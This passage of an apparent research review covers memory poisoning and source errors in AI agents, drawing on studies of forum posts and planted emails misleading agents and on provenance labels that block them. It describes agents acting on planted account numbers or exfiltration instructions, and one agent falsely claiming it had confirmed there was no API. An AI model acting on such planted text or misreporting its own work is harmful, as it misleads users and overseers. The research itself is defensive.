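The worst results, 91% saved and 76% misled, come from the strongest request and the version with a single post. Web search reduced the 76% to 42%. The bottom right figure of 18% is probably closer to ordinary use, though it still depends on the user asking for a thorough review. In the first row, which serves as a baseline, agents that had saved nothing never gave the wrong answer in the new session, so the later errors must have come from the notes.

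Zhang and colleagues compare these results to source-monitoring errors and to the sleeper effect. But a sleeper effect requires a message that readers distrust at first, and the agents had little reason to distrust the posts. The researchers also didn't measure how a post's influence changed over time. They didn't compare notes that named the forum with notes that left it out, so some agents might have repeated the claims even if their notes had named it. A closer test would have an agent reject a post, save its content with or without the reason for the rejection, and answer a question about it in a new session.

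The results apply to the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. On 16 February, after the study, someone proposed removing background checks from the session record when they find nothing to report, and a later update made this change. Zhang and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as background reading and conversation share a context.

### A summary mistaken for the agent's own finding

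Compaction can cause source errors within a single task. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a coding agent whose user wanted to copy text from a terminal program without stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out in its reasoning that it could intercept the program's copy function, but its context filled up before it had built anything. After compaction, it told the user that this was impossible and delivered a workaround.

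Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that moment, changing only how the software shortened the history. They counted how often the agent then built what it had planned.

| What the agent had after compaction | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| Full history, no compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Its visible messages word for word, with a tool for recovering the rest | 24 of 35 |
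| A shortened digest, with a search tool | 12 of 35 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |

The researchers designed the best of the three compaction methods themselves, but the scorers didn't know which method each run had used.

The model that wrote the summaries couldn't see the reasoning behind the agent's decision. In 26 of 35 runs, it wrote without qualification that an extension couldn't change the copying. Some agents then treated this claim as their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier there's no public API" for changing the copying, though it hadn't confirmed this.

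Woolford and Suzuki call this a classic source-monitoring error. Of the 35 agents, 31 indicated that they were working from a second-hand account, either by mentioning the compaction or by referring to the summary as something reported to them. But they still didn't track where each claim in the summary came from. Such a mistake could be harmful if other models resemble Gemma, which kept its answers more often when the conversation presented them as its own.

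The evidence that this confusion caused the failures is weaker. A negative verdict in the summary had no clear link to whether a Qwen run kept the plan, and several agents rejected the verdict after rereading the code. Agents that used the digest, which contained no such verdict, lost the plan about as often as those that used the summary. The quotations also come from an exploratory reading of runs on a single task.

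The summary had a stronger effect on GPT-6.1 Terra. Terra kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs when it had its earlier visible messages but not its earlier reasoning, and in none of 20 runs when it had a summary. All 20 summaries described the work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copying. Terra's reasoning is hidden, so nobody can check whether it mistook the summary's conclusion for its own.

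### What a record of sources must contain

A provenance record, stored with a note, describes where the note came from and how it has changed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists what the record should include: the type of source, the time, who wrote the note, the evidence behind it, how the text was transformed, how confident the writer was, and any later updates. The time would have shown that the note about Alice was old. A record of the transformation would have shown the coding agent that a summariser had written the verdict. Wang and colleagues also want notes to distinguish observations from inferences. None of the memory systems they reviewed fully supported handling conflicting notes or checking them against evidence.

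Software should keep this record, because a model's reports of its own sources are unreliable. In the delayed word-pair tests, Ranjan and colleagues found that models were on average just as confident when they named the wrong source as when they named the right one. A label inside the note's text is also easy to forge, as Kwon's false "system of record" showed.

Xu and colleagues therefore store the source, its level of trust and the note's history in fields that the model can't edit. Their main rule is that rewriting must not raise a claim's authority:

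authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

Before the agent acts, the software compares this authority with the risk of the action. Outside text is enough to justify looking something up, but a purchase or a password change needs the user's recorded confirmation. In the reported tests, the agent took no unauthorised high-risk actions. This result follows almost directly from the rule if the labels are correct, so the difficulty is getting the labels right.

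The rule is a cautious standard for granting permission but a poor one for judging truth. If a web page independently agrees with something the user said, the claim becomes more likely to be true, but the rule, read literally, lowers the claim's authority because the web page is now one of its sources.

### Whether models use the record

A record that software enforces can work even if the model ignores it. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured how much models do on their own. Six models worked as office assistants through 60 simulated sessions, reading emails and documents that sometimes contained a false account number or a standing instruction to copy material to an outsider. The table shows how often a planted item later caused a wrong action.

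| Model | No labels | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

When enforcement was on, the software asked the user before acting on an untrusted note. The 5% for Llama comes from a simulated user who approved one in ten of the false items.

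Labels worked much better here than Kwon's "unverified" tag, at least for four of the models. These models are newer, and Motwani suggests that training them to give less authority to tool results may have taught them to respect labels, though the study didn't test this. The labels also came from the software and named the document behind each note. The planted texts were simple and weren't designed to get around the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

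When models had both a trusted and an untrusted note and used one of them, they chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. When they had only untrusted notes, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini and Claude Haiku 5.5 never acted on them, but GPT-6.1 Terra did in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349. This fits Kwon's result with the staff directory. Models seem to use source information well when they can compare two claims, but many do badly when they have only one.

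The protection sometimes interrupts users unnecessarily, because much of what arrives by email is true. With no attacker and the labels enforced, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user. For most of the rest, the user had to answer one question or give one confirmation for each fact that had come from outside. The software then stored the fact as the user's own statement.

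Showing labels without enforcing them hurt the careful models' results more. Gemini completed only 70% of requests without involving the user, because the software merged the user's answers with older, untrusted notes on the same subject and gave the merged note the lower level of trust. Gemini then asked again. Of its 155 exchanges with the user, 80 concerned something the user had already told it. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate solved the problem.

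A record of sources also makes it possible to remove false notes later. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. Without source labels, between 67% and 93% of the saved false items stayed in memory, because the notes didn't show which document they came from. The software removed all of them when the notes had labels, but each label covered a whole session, so the software would also have removed any true facts the agent had noted in the same session as a false one.
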